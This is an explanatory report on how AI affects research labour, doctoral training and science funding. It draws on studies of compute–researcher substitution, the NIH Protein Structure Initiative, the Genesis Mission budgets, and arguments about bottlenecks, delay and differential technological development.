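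*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) studied AI systems that classify images or find objects in them. It compared each system's improvement over earlier ones with the computing it used and the publication records of the researchers who built it. Its estimates of the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers were close to 1, which means that if the price of computing changed, the share of the budget spent on each would stay about the same.

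Switching to AI methods could still move money away from staff. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that a laboratory using these methods should spend 29% to 44% of its budget on computing, whereas American universities spend about 4% of their direct research costs on equipment and software. If a laboratory with a fixed budget raised computing from 5% to 35% of the total and spent the rest on staff, its staff spending would fall by about a third. The study covers only two tasks, both with plenty of data, so it is unclear how far its estimate applies to other research.

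Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the same elasticity for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They got opposite results from two versions of their model.

In one version, the companies buy computing power, which became much cheaper relative to salaries. They bought much more of it per employee, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. The other version uses the number of experiments a company can run on models close to the size of its largest. These models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to salaries, even though computing got cheaper, and the estimate is −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow an elasticity below zero, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

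The difference matters a lot for jobs. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million a year, half on computing and half on staff, and the price of computing halves. The table shows what happens to the number of staff if salaries don't change:

| Elasticity of substitution | Staff on a fixed budget | Staff if the elasticity of demand for results is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | up 33% | up 78% |
| 1 | no change | up 41% |
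| 2.58 | down 50% | down 22% |

Cheaper computing raises demand for staff only if the elasticity of demand for results is higher than the elasticity of substitution between computing and staff. A field can therefore lose staff even when demand for its results is elastic, if computing replaces people easily enough.

The data can't settle which of Whitfill and Wu's answers is right. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and their headcounts include people who don't do research. They also had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of what it used to train its models. They describe their checks as giving similar results, but when they calculated the price of computing differently, the estimate from their first version fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which makes computing and staff complements in that version too.

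Both studies also describe a period when researchers mostly used computing to run experiments. AI agents use computing to do researchers' own work, so computing is probably a closer substitute for staff now than it was then. A shortage of people may still limit progress, however. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists shortages of human labour and of computing for experiments among the possible bottlenecks in AI research.

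### Doctoral places and jobs in 2025 and 2026

American universities have been admitting fewer doctoral students, but the evidence points to money and visas rather than AI as the cause. Miller and Smith, in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations*, report that 55 major research universities made 15% fewer doctoral admissions for autumn 2026 than for the year before. These admissions are offers, not enrolments, as the University of Arizona's *U of A grows doctoral admissions, talent* explains. Arizona's own offers rose by 1%.

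Miller and Smith blame cancelled grants, slow new awards and proposed budget cuts, which make universities reluctant to promise students five or six years of support. They work for the Association of American Universities, which campaigns for federal research funding, but individual universities and departments give similar reasons:

- The University of Pennsylvania took 527 new doctoral students in 2025, down from 656, because of uncertainty about federal funding, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).
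- First-year enrolment in American graduate physics programmes fell by an estimated 7% to 9% in 2025, according to AIP's *Estimated Decline in New Graduate Physics Program Enrollments, Fall 2025* (2025). Among programmes that had planned to take fewer students, more than half cited lost or uncertain federal funding.
- At physics departments that award doctorates, the fall was 270 students, and 171 of them were international. AIP calls it the largest since 1994, apart from the pandemic.

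Applications also fit this explanation. For autumn 2026, applications from American students rose by 3%, while those from international students fell by 21%. If fear of AI were putting people off research careers, we would expect fewer American applicants too. But these figures don't rule out a smaller effect of AI on how many places universities offer. A breakdown by field would help, because AI should reduce places sooner in mathematics than in organic chemistry, whereas a general funding cut should affect both.

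There appear to be no figures yet that separate AI's effect on postdoc posts or total research employment in 2025 and 2026 from the effect of the cuts. Miller and Smith describe a single laboratory that let postdocs and full-time researchers go after losing federal support.

Fourie cites mixed evidence from other work. Studies of payrolls and résumés found less entry-level hiring in occupations exposed to AI, but another study found only small average effects on the labour market.

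Budget cuts and AI could also reinforce each other. A professor who can't afford a new student may use an AI agent instead, and may not look for a student when the money returns. If this happens often, the number of doctoral places won't fully recover even if federal funding does.

### Who will train the next experts?

Beginners learn research by doing its routine parts. A new assistant in economics cleans data and writes code for a senior economist in return for supervision and perhaps a letter of recommendation. Fourie describes a model by Garicano and Rayo in which this exchange lasts only while the beginner's work is worth more to the senior person than the time spent teaching.

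Suppose a new research assistant's analysis saves a professor 20 hours of work but takes 15 hours to supervise. The professor gains five hours, and the assistant learns something. If an AI agent can do the same analysis and the professor needs only two hours to check it, giving the work to the assistant saves those two hours but still takes 15 hours of supervision, so the professor loses 13 hours.

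The professor also has little reason to consider the field's future needs, because training an expert takes many years and the expert will probably work somewhere else. The field can therefore train too few people even if every professor chooses sensibly, and the shortage may not appear for a decade.

Keeping the assistants' jobs wouldn't necessarily solve this. Fourie points out that people learn to notice when data look wrong by building an analysis from the raw data, and may not learn this if they only review an agent's code. Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026), in *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, warn of a generation that can operate the tools of science but can't question them. They call their position intentionally exaggerated and offer no data on whether researchers' skills have declined.

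Earlier tools also took over work that beginners used to do. Economists no longer invert matrices by hand, and this doesn't seem to have made them worse at economics. But beginners could still learn by doing the rest of the project, whereas an AI agent can do most of the steps.

Universities could respond by paying for training directly, instead of relying on beginners to do useful work in exchange for supervision. AI might help by teaching the beginners. If AI also learns to make expert judgements, a shortage of human experts would do less harm. A field would fare worst if AI did the beginners' work well but never became good enough to replace the experts.

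### Per result, per field and overall

A field might have 1,000 researchers who produce 1,000 results a year. If AI halves the human work in each result and funders want 50% more results, the field needs only 750 researchers. If the funders then use the money saved to hire 250 people in another field, the total number of researchers in science stays the same even though the first field has shrunk.

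Needing fewer researchers per result is the most likely of the three outcomes, since most of these tools are meant to save human work. Structural biologists may already spend somewhat less time on each structure. This kind of saving is hard to see in the number of people per paper, because each paper can include more work than before, as economists' papers seem to have done.

Whether a field shrinks depends on its budget and on how much of its work still needs people. Pure mathematics and theoretical computer science are most at risk of shrinking, and many young mathematicians already expect jobs to be harder to get. An occupation can also disappear while the field around it grows, as happened to human computers.

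The total number of researchers would fall only if AI saved work in many fields at once and funders kept the savings or spent them on computing and equipment instead of people.

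## How do science funders respond when research becomes cheaper?

From 2000 to 2017, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid laboratories to produce protein structures in bulk to lower the cost of each one. The cost per structure fell by about half, but an expert panel still judged the main centres poor value. Years later, the centres' structures helped train AlphaFold. Funders now have to make similar decisions about AI long before anyone can tell which were right.

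### The Protein Structure Initiative

By 2000, DNA sequencing had revealed a vast number of proteins that nobody had studied. Proteins with similar sequences usually fold in similar ways, so NIH set up the Protein Structure Initiative (PSI) to measure at least one structure in each large family and have computers model the rest. Norvell, who directed the programme, describes it in *The Protein Structure Initiative, Five Years Later* as a ten-year, $600 million effort. It started with nine centres, which built automated production lines, and from 2005 it concentrated on four large ones.

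Chandonia and Brenner, in *The Impact of Structural Genomics*, compared the centres' costs up to January 2005 with estimates for ordinary laboratories. (Both worked at one of the centres.)

| Result | Average cost at PSI centres | Estimated cost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Any structure | $211,000 | $250,000 to $300,000 |
| Structure unlike any known one | $364,000 | $532,000 to $1.9 million |
| First structure in a protein family | $1.0 million | $1.5 million to $5.5 million |
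| New fold or distant group of families | $2.2 million | $2.0 million to $7.3 million |

These averages include the expensive early years. In the last year of the study, a structure cost $138,000 on average and $67,000 at the best centre. But the centres mostly solved smaller proteins. After adjusting for size, Chandonia and Brenner estimated that year's saving at only 15% to 34%.

According to Mohnen and Gans, fewer than 3% of the proteins selected by the Protein Structure Initiative (PSI) led to a structure in the Protein Data Bank, at a cost of roughly $66,000 to $138,000 per structure. That is at most about $2,000 to $4,000 per selected protein. The PSI's centres could tolerate so many failures because they dropped difficult proteins and moved on to others, which a biologist who needs the structure of one particular protein can't do.

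Other scientists also made less use of the results. Papers on a sample of structures from these centres and similar ones abroad were cited 11 times on average, compared with 21 times for papers on structures from ordinary laboratories. Chandonia and Brenner found that the cost per citation was about the same for both, so although mass production had made structures cheaper, it had not clearly made useful knowledge cheaper.

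The panel reached a harsher verdict in 2007. NIGMS's *Report of the Protein Structure Initiative Assessment Panel*, published by the NIH institute that funded the programme, praises the production lines and the new methods. It puts the cost of the first two phases at $765 million, and concludes that the large centres were "not cost-effective in terms of benefit to biomedical research". The panel gave several reasons:

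- Sequencing kept revealing new protein families, so the PSI could never cover them all.
- Most of the structures had little connection to any known biological function.
- Most biologists didn't know that the structures existed.
- Computer models of related proteins had not become much more accurate.

The institute's director, Jeremy Berg, replied that most of the new families were tiny, so good coverage was still possible. He also said the four large centres cost about $40 million a year, whereas the panel had based its calculation on about $85 million for the whole programme.

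NIH redirected the Protein Structure Initiative (PSI) towards biologically important proteins in 2010, then announced in 2013 that it would close it. Scientific American's *Two 'Big Science' NIH Programs Get the Ax* describes the reasons. Automatic cuts had reduced NIH's budget by 5%, and the agency was already rejecting more than 80% of grant applications. An advisory council thought the PSI had succeeded but run its course, and the institute's new director preferred to fund projects that scientists proposed themselves. Gregory Petsko, a crystallographer who wanted the PSI ended, thought a few hundred individual scientists would have chosen better proteins.

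NIH therefore stopped buying structures in bulk after the price fell. Its demand had become inelastic, as demand for cotton cloth did once people had enough of it.

### Was the panel wrong?

The Protein Structure Initiative (PSI) produced more than 9,400 protein structures, according to *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank* (Michalska and Joachimiak, 2021). AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures, so the PSI supplied at most 6% of them. But the PSI's structures were unusually varied. In the last year that Chandonia and Brenner studied, programmes around the world that determined structures in bulk produced about a fifth of all new structures and about half of those that were the first for their protein family.

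Michalska and Joachimiak say these programmes produced training data that greatly improved prediction. Standley, Nakanishi and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of structural genomics*, say the same of Protein 3000, a Japanese programme, and argue that its critics judged it too hastily. Joachimiak worked on the PSI and Standley on the computing side of the Japanese programme, so both have an interest in the programmes being judged well.

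AlphaFold needed a large public archive of protein structures, but it could probably have worked without the ones contributed by the Protein Structure Initiative (PSI). In *OpenFold* (2024), Ahdritz and colleagues retrained a copy of AlphaFold on much smaller samples of the data. About 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the total, gave nearly the same accuracy.

The panel wrote that there was no compelling evidence that more novel structures would decisively improve modelling, which was true of the methods available in 2007. It also complained that the PSI spent too little on computational methods, and its recommendation to do more work on prediction turned out to be good advice. If the panel made a mistake, it was valuing the structures only by what people could do with them at the time.

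### What the US Department of Energy is buying

The best-known American AI-for-science programme is the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025 and the Department of Energy leads. Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that it aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, which would require about 7% growth a year.

The Department of Energy selected 278 projects in July 2026 from a $293 million call for proposals, according to *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Universities lead 168 of them and national laboratories lead 87. The teams also get access to AI models, agents and supercomputers. The largest project, worth $60 million over three years, will use AI to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. Selection didn't guarantee funding, since the department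 could still cancel a project during negotiations.

In October the Department of Energy announced another $159 million for 12 larger projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026). One will make the database of RNA structures five times as large so that AI can learn from it. The PSI ended up doing something similar for proteins, but the RNA project is intended for training AI from the start. Another project will build software that runs particle accelerators without human operators.

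Some of the money goes to individual researchers and graduate students. On the same day, the department announced $96 million for early-career researchers (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026). It also launched a graduate fellowship with placements in national laboratories and companies (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership*, 2026).

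### New money or moved money?

The president's 2027 budget request would cut funding for the Department of Energy's Office of Science by $1.1 billion, to $7.14 billion, according to the department. But the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* shows funding for all the programmes under the official who oversees that office rising by $116 million, to $8.38 billion.

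The two figures are consistent if the larger total includes a proposed $1.2 billion Office of AI and Quantum. BCSE, a clean-energy trade group, reports that the administration would pay for this office with unspent money from hydrogen projects. The total would then rise slightly while existing research programmes lost more than a billion dollars.

*DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the DOE's request would reduce research funding in most science divisions, with deep cuts to Earth and environmental research. When Manso and colleagues compared AI with older methods, AI most often gave better results for less computing in Earth and space science. A funder that responded mainly to falling costs would have little reason to single out this area for cuts. The administration wanted to eliminate climate research for political reasons, which mattered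 more than the cost of the research.

Congress decides what the department can spend, so a budget request is only a proposal. According to Zhang, Darío Gil, who runs the Genesis Mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that Gil has also spent months asking Congress for more money.

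The US government plans to shift research money toward AI. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in science, covering research awards, datasets and facilities. Its science adviser told Congress that the money would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The pledge therefore mainly changes what the agencies fund, rather than increasing their budgets.

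### Other funders

The table gives the sums that other funders announced in 2025 and early 2026.

| Funder | Sum | What it buys | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | $75 million, plus $77 million from Nvidia | Open AI models for science, and computing | NSF's budget and a company |
| NSF | Up to $100 million | Automated laboratories that scientists can run remotely | NSF's budget |
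| UK Research and Innovation | £1.6 billion over four years | AI research, computing and training | A fixed four-year budget |
| European Union | €107 million | A pilot institute that pools computing, data and people | Horizon Europe, its existing research programme |
| European Union | €600 million planned | Access to computing | Horizon Europe |
| AI for Math Fund | $18 million for 29 projects | Software, datasets and researchers' time | XTX Markets, a trading firm |

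Only the companies' contributions are clearly new money for science. The public funders chose to spend more of their existing money on AI, which leaves less for everything else. NSF's two AI programmes are also small compared with the nearly $1 billion in grants that, according to Kovac, lawmakers accused it of holding up.

The mathematics fund is small by comparison, but supporting mathematicians costs little. Its $18 million would have bought only a few runs like the one behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. A philanthropist can't outspend the AI companies on proofs, so it makes sense to fund shared tools and libraries that the companies have less reason to maintain.

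Ferguson, LaFleur and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)*, summarise an NSF workshop where scientists asked for computing, data archives, self-driving laboratories and jobs for people trained in both AI and a science. They declined to rank these requests. The Energy Sciences Coalition (2026), which represents universities, companies and laboratories, made more money for core research in the physical sciences its top recommendation for 2028. But its largest proposed increase, $600 million, is for a group of national missions that includes Genesis, compared with $400 million for foundational research.

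### Limits on grant applications

AI has also made it easier to apply for grants. In July 2025 NIH announced that it would accept no more than six applications a year from any lead researcher, starting that September. It had found a researcher who submitted more than 40 in a single round. NIH also said it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicants' original ideas.

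Suppose a funder can pay for 1,000 projects and receives 5,000 applications. If AI halves the time it takes to write an application and everybody responds by writing twice as many, the funder receives 10,000. Applicants then write ten applications for each grant instead of five, so they spend as much time as before, and reviewers have twice as much to read.

A limit of six applications stops the most extreme cases but, like arXiv's limit on papers, doesn't stop many people from each submitting a little more. The rule on AI-written text is also hard to enforce, because reviewers can't reliably tell whether a person or an AI wrote a good paragraph. A funder could instead ask for two-page outlines first and invite full applications only for the best ones, so reviewers would spend less time on applications that took little effort to write.

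### Should funders favour the fields that AI speeds up most?

Funding research where results are cheap sounds like common sense, since a dollar buys more of them. It works if people want those results for their own sake, or if other scientists already have many uses waiting for them.

Spending more on the research that has become cheaper works badly when each result has to pass through a slow, expensive step. Suppose finding a promising drug target costs $1 million and testing it costs $10 million. If AI cuts the cost of finding one to $100,000, the total cost of finding and testing a target falls from $11 million to $10.1 million, or by 8%. If the funder then spends an extra $10 million on finding targets, it gets 100 more targets but no additional tests.

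The production lines of NIH's Protein Structure Initiative turned out structures faster than biologists could work out what the proteins did. NIH measured success by the number of novel structures, so the centres had little reason to slow down and study the interesting proteins.

Public money may be least needed where AI helps most. OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open mathematical problems without asking a science agency to pay for them. A funder that supported similar work could pay for results that a company would have given away a few months later. Public money would do more for the parts of mathematics that companies neglect, such as teaching and explaining the proofs.

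### Should they pay for the bottlenecks?

In the drug example, making target discovery free would lower the cost of a tested target by another 1%, while making tests 20% cheaper would lower it by about 20%. This is the main argument for funding the steps that remain slow despite AI, and Jones's model of research bottlenecks supports the same conclusion.

It is easier to recommend that funders target bottlenecks than to identify them. The founders of the Protein Structure Initiative (PSI) thought biology was short of protein structures. The 2007 panel thought the narrowest bottleneck in structural biology was making proteins that dissolve, and that knowledge of what proteins do mattered more than extra structures. *Structural bio meeting folds*, a conference report in The Scientist, says that one bottleneck seemed to ease as another appeared. It puts the cost of a structure at the best four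 centres in 2005 at $87,000, but adds that the full cost, starting from the gene, was still high because crystals were so hard to grow.

Money can't shorten every delay in research, such as the wait for mice to age. Other delays come from rules, and a funder can shorten its own grant cycle for much less than a robotic laboratory costs.

A funder may also pay to ease a bottleneck that AI soon removes. NIH spent 17 years trying to make protein structures cheaper to determine by experiment, and AlphaFold then predicted hundreds of millions of structures. This risk is smaller if the spending produces data that AI can learn from. Britain's OpenBind project, which the government backed with up to £8 million in 2025, is producing such data by measuring how large numbers of drug-like molecules attach to proteins. But laboratories already have their own reasons to study this. According to Mohnen and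 Gans, they have too little reason to determine the first structures of proteins unlike any already solved, so a funder may add more to AI's training data by paying for those.

Paying to relieve bottlenecks is the best general policy of the three, as long as the funder keeps checking where the delays are. A 17-year commitment to a single bottleneck is much harder to defend.

### Should they wait?

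If research is getting cheaper quickly, a funder could save its money and buy more results later. Suppose the money earns 5% a year and the cost per result falls by 30% a year. After one year, the budget would buy 1.05/0.7 = 1.5 times as many results. After five years, it would buy 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 times as many.

In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), astronomers Gottbrath and colleagues pointed out that a very long calculation may finish sooner if it starts later, on a faster computer. If speeds double every 18 months, waiting brings forward the finish of any calculation that would take more than 26 months on today's computers. A five-year calculation would finish about a year earlier if its owner waited 22 months to start it.

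But if a funder repeats the calculation for research budgets five years later, the result is again to wait. As long as costs keep falling at that rate, a funder that followed this rule would never spend anything. The calculation leaves out the value of having results sooner. With these numbers, waiting another year is worthwhile only if a result loses less than a third of its value by arriving a year late.

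The table shows how the 7.6 changes under less convenient assumptions. A number below 1 means the funder should have spent the money immediately.

| What happens during the five years | Value compared with spending now |
|---|---|
| Costs fall 30% a year and delay does no harm | 7.6 |
| Each year of delay takes 20% off a result's value | 2.5 |
| Each year of delay takes 40% off a result's value | 0.6 |
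| Costs fall by only 12% a year | 2.4 |
| Only half of the cost falls by 30% a year | 2.2 |
| Rebuilding the research team takes a third of the money | 5.1 |
| 20% annual loss from delay, 12% annual fall in costs, and rebuilding | 0.5 |

Delay takes away much of the value of a treatment for a common disease, because patients die in the meantime, but very little of the value of a better catalogue of distant galaxies. Early results also help scientists choose later projects, so a funder that waits must choose with less information.

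The cost of replacing lost skills is harder to estimate. An American doctorate takes five or six years, and a field that stops hiring for five years loses students who would have become its next experts. Some of the scientists who leave will find better-paid work and never return. The assumption that a third of the budget could rebuild a team may be optimistic if only a few people know how to do the experiments.

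Forecasts of falling costs have a mixed record. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell by about 82% a year between October 2007 and October 2011, but by only about 12% a year after October 2015. A funder that expected the earlier rate to continue would have been badly wrong. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind predicting a "golden era" of discovery within ten years, and Sam Altman of OpenAI predicting the discovery of "all of physics". MIT FutureTech thinks AI will transform science but is "cautiously ambivalent" about the size of these claims. A funder that cancelled experiments because of such predictions would be taking a large risk.

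Costs may also stop falling if everyone waits for research to get cheaper. Companies built better sequencing machines partly because laboratories were buying them, and AlphaFold could be trained on known protein structures because laboratories had kept measuring them while prediction was still poor.

Most government agencies couldn't follow the policy anyway, because they don't earn interest on their budgets and politicians tend to find other uses for unspent money. One example is the plan to pay for an AI office with unspent hydrogen funds.

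Waiting makes sense for some work, such as a large calculation, a routine survey of existing data, or a proof that no one needs urgently. A funder can postpone these without closing a laboratory, and spend the money now on experiments that AI won't make cheaper soon.

### Does the order of discoveries matter?

All three policies treat more results as better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that funders should also care about which technologies arrive first. In *Existential Risks* (2002) and *Superintelligence* (2014), he proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect people, especially from risks that could destroy civilisation.

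Bostrom assumes that if science continues, people will eventually develop nearly every important technology that is possible. If he is right, a single funder has little power over whether a dangerous technology appears, but it may be able to speed up the defence against it. For example, in 2016 the US standards agency began looking for encryption that could resist quantum computers. It published its first standards for it in 2024, before anyone had built a quantum computer that could break older encryption.

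Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and a defence against it in 15, and that each year without the defence carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is about 4.9%. If a funder brings the defence forward by three years, the gap shrinks to two years and the risk to about 2%. If AI instead makes all research 25% faster, the technologies arrive after 8 and 12 years, and the risk is about 3.9%. Faster science helps a little in this example, but changing the order helps much more. (If AI sped up only the dangerous technology, the risk would rise.)

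The most serious objection is that funders can't predict which research will turn out to be protective. Knowledge of how a virus spreads can help people design a vaccine or a weapon. Some scientists have defended experiments that make viruses more transmissible as preparation for pandemics, while others consider the experiments dangerous. In 2007, a panel of leading structural biologists could not foresee how people would use protein structures 13 years later, so a committee is unlikely to be much better at predicting the uses of whole technologies.

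Another objection is that slowing a technology in one country may simply move it elsewhere. That is a good reason not to rely on slowing technology, but paying for defences can help even if nobody else cooperates. Bostrom's assumption of eventual discovery may also be too strong. Societies have abandoned some possible technologies or left them undeveloped for decades, and a delay that long can be worth having.

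Once funders pay extra for protective research, applicants also have a reason to describe whatever they already do as protective. This would matter more under a rule the US government proposed in 2026, which would let political appointees rather than scientific reviewers choose which projects receive grants.

These objections weaken the case for ranking every field by its long-term danger. They matter less for research that would be useful under almost any forecast, such as detecting new diseases early, making vaccines faster or finding errors in AI-generated results. AI is likely to make much of this work cheaper too, but companies can't easily charge for preventing a pandemic, so other funders will have to pay for it.
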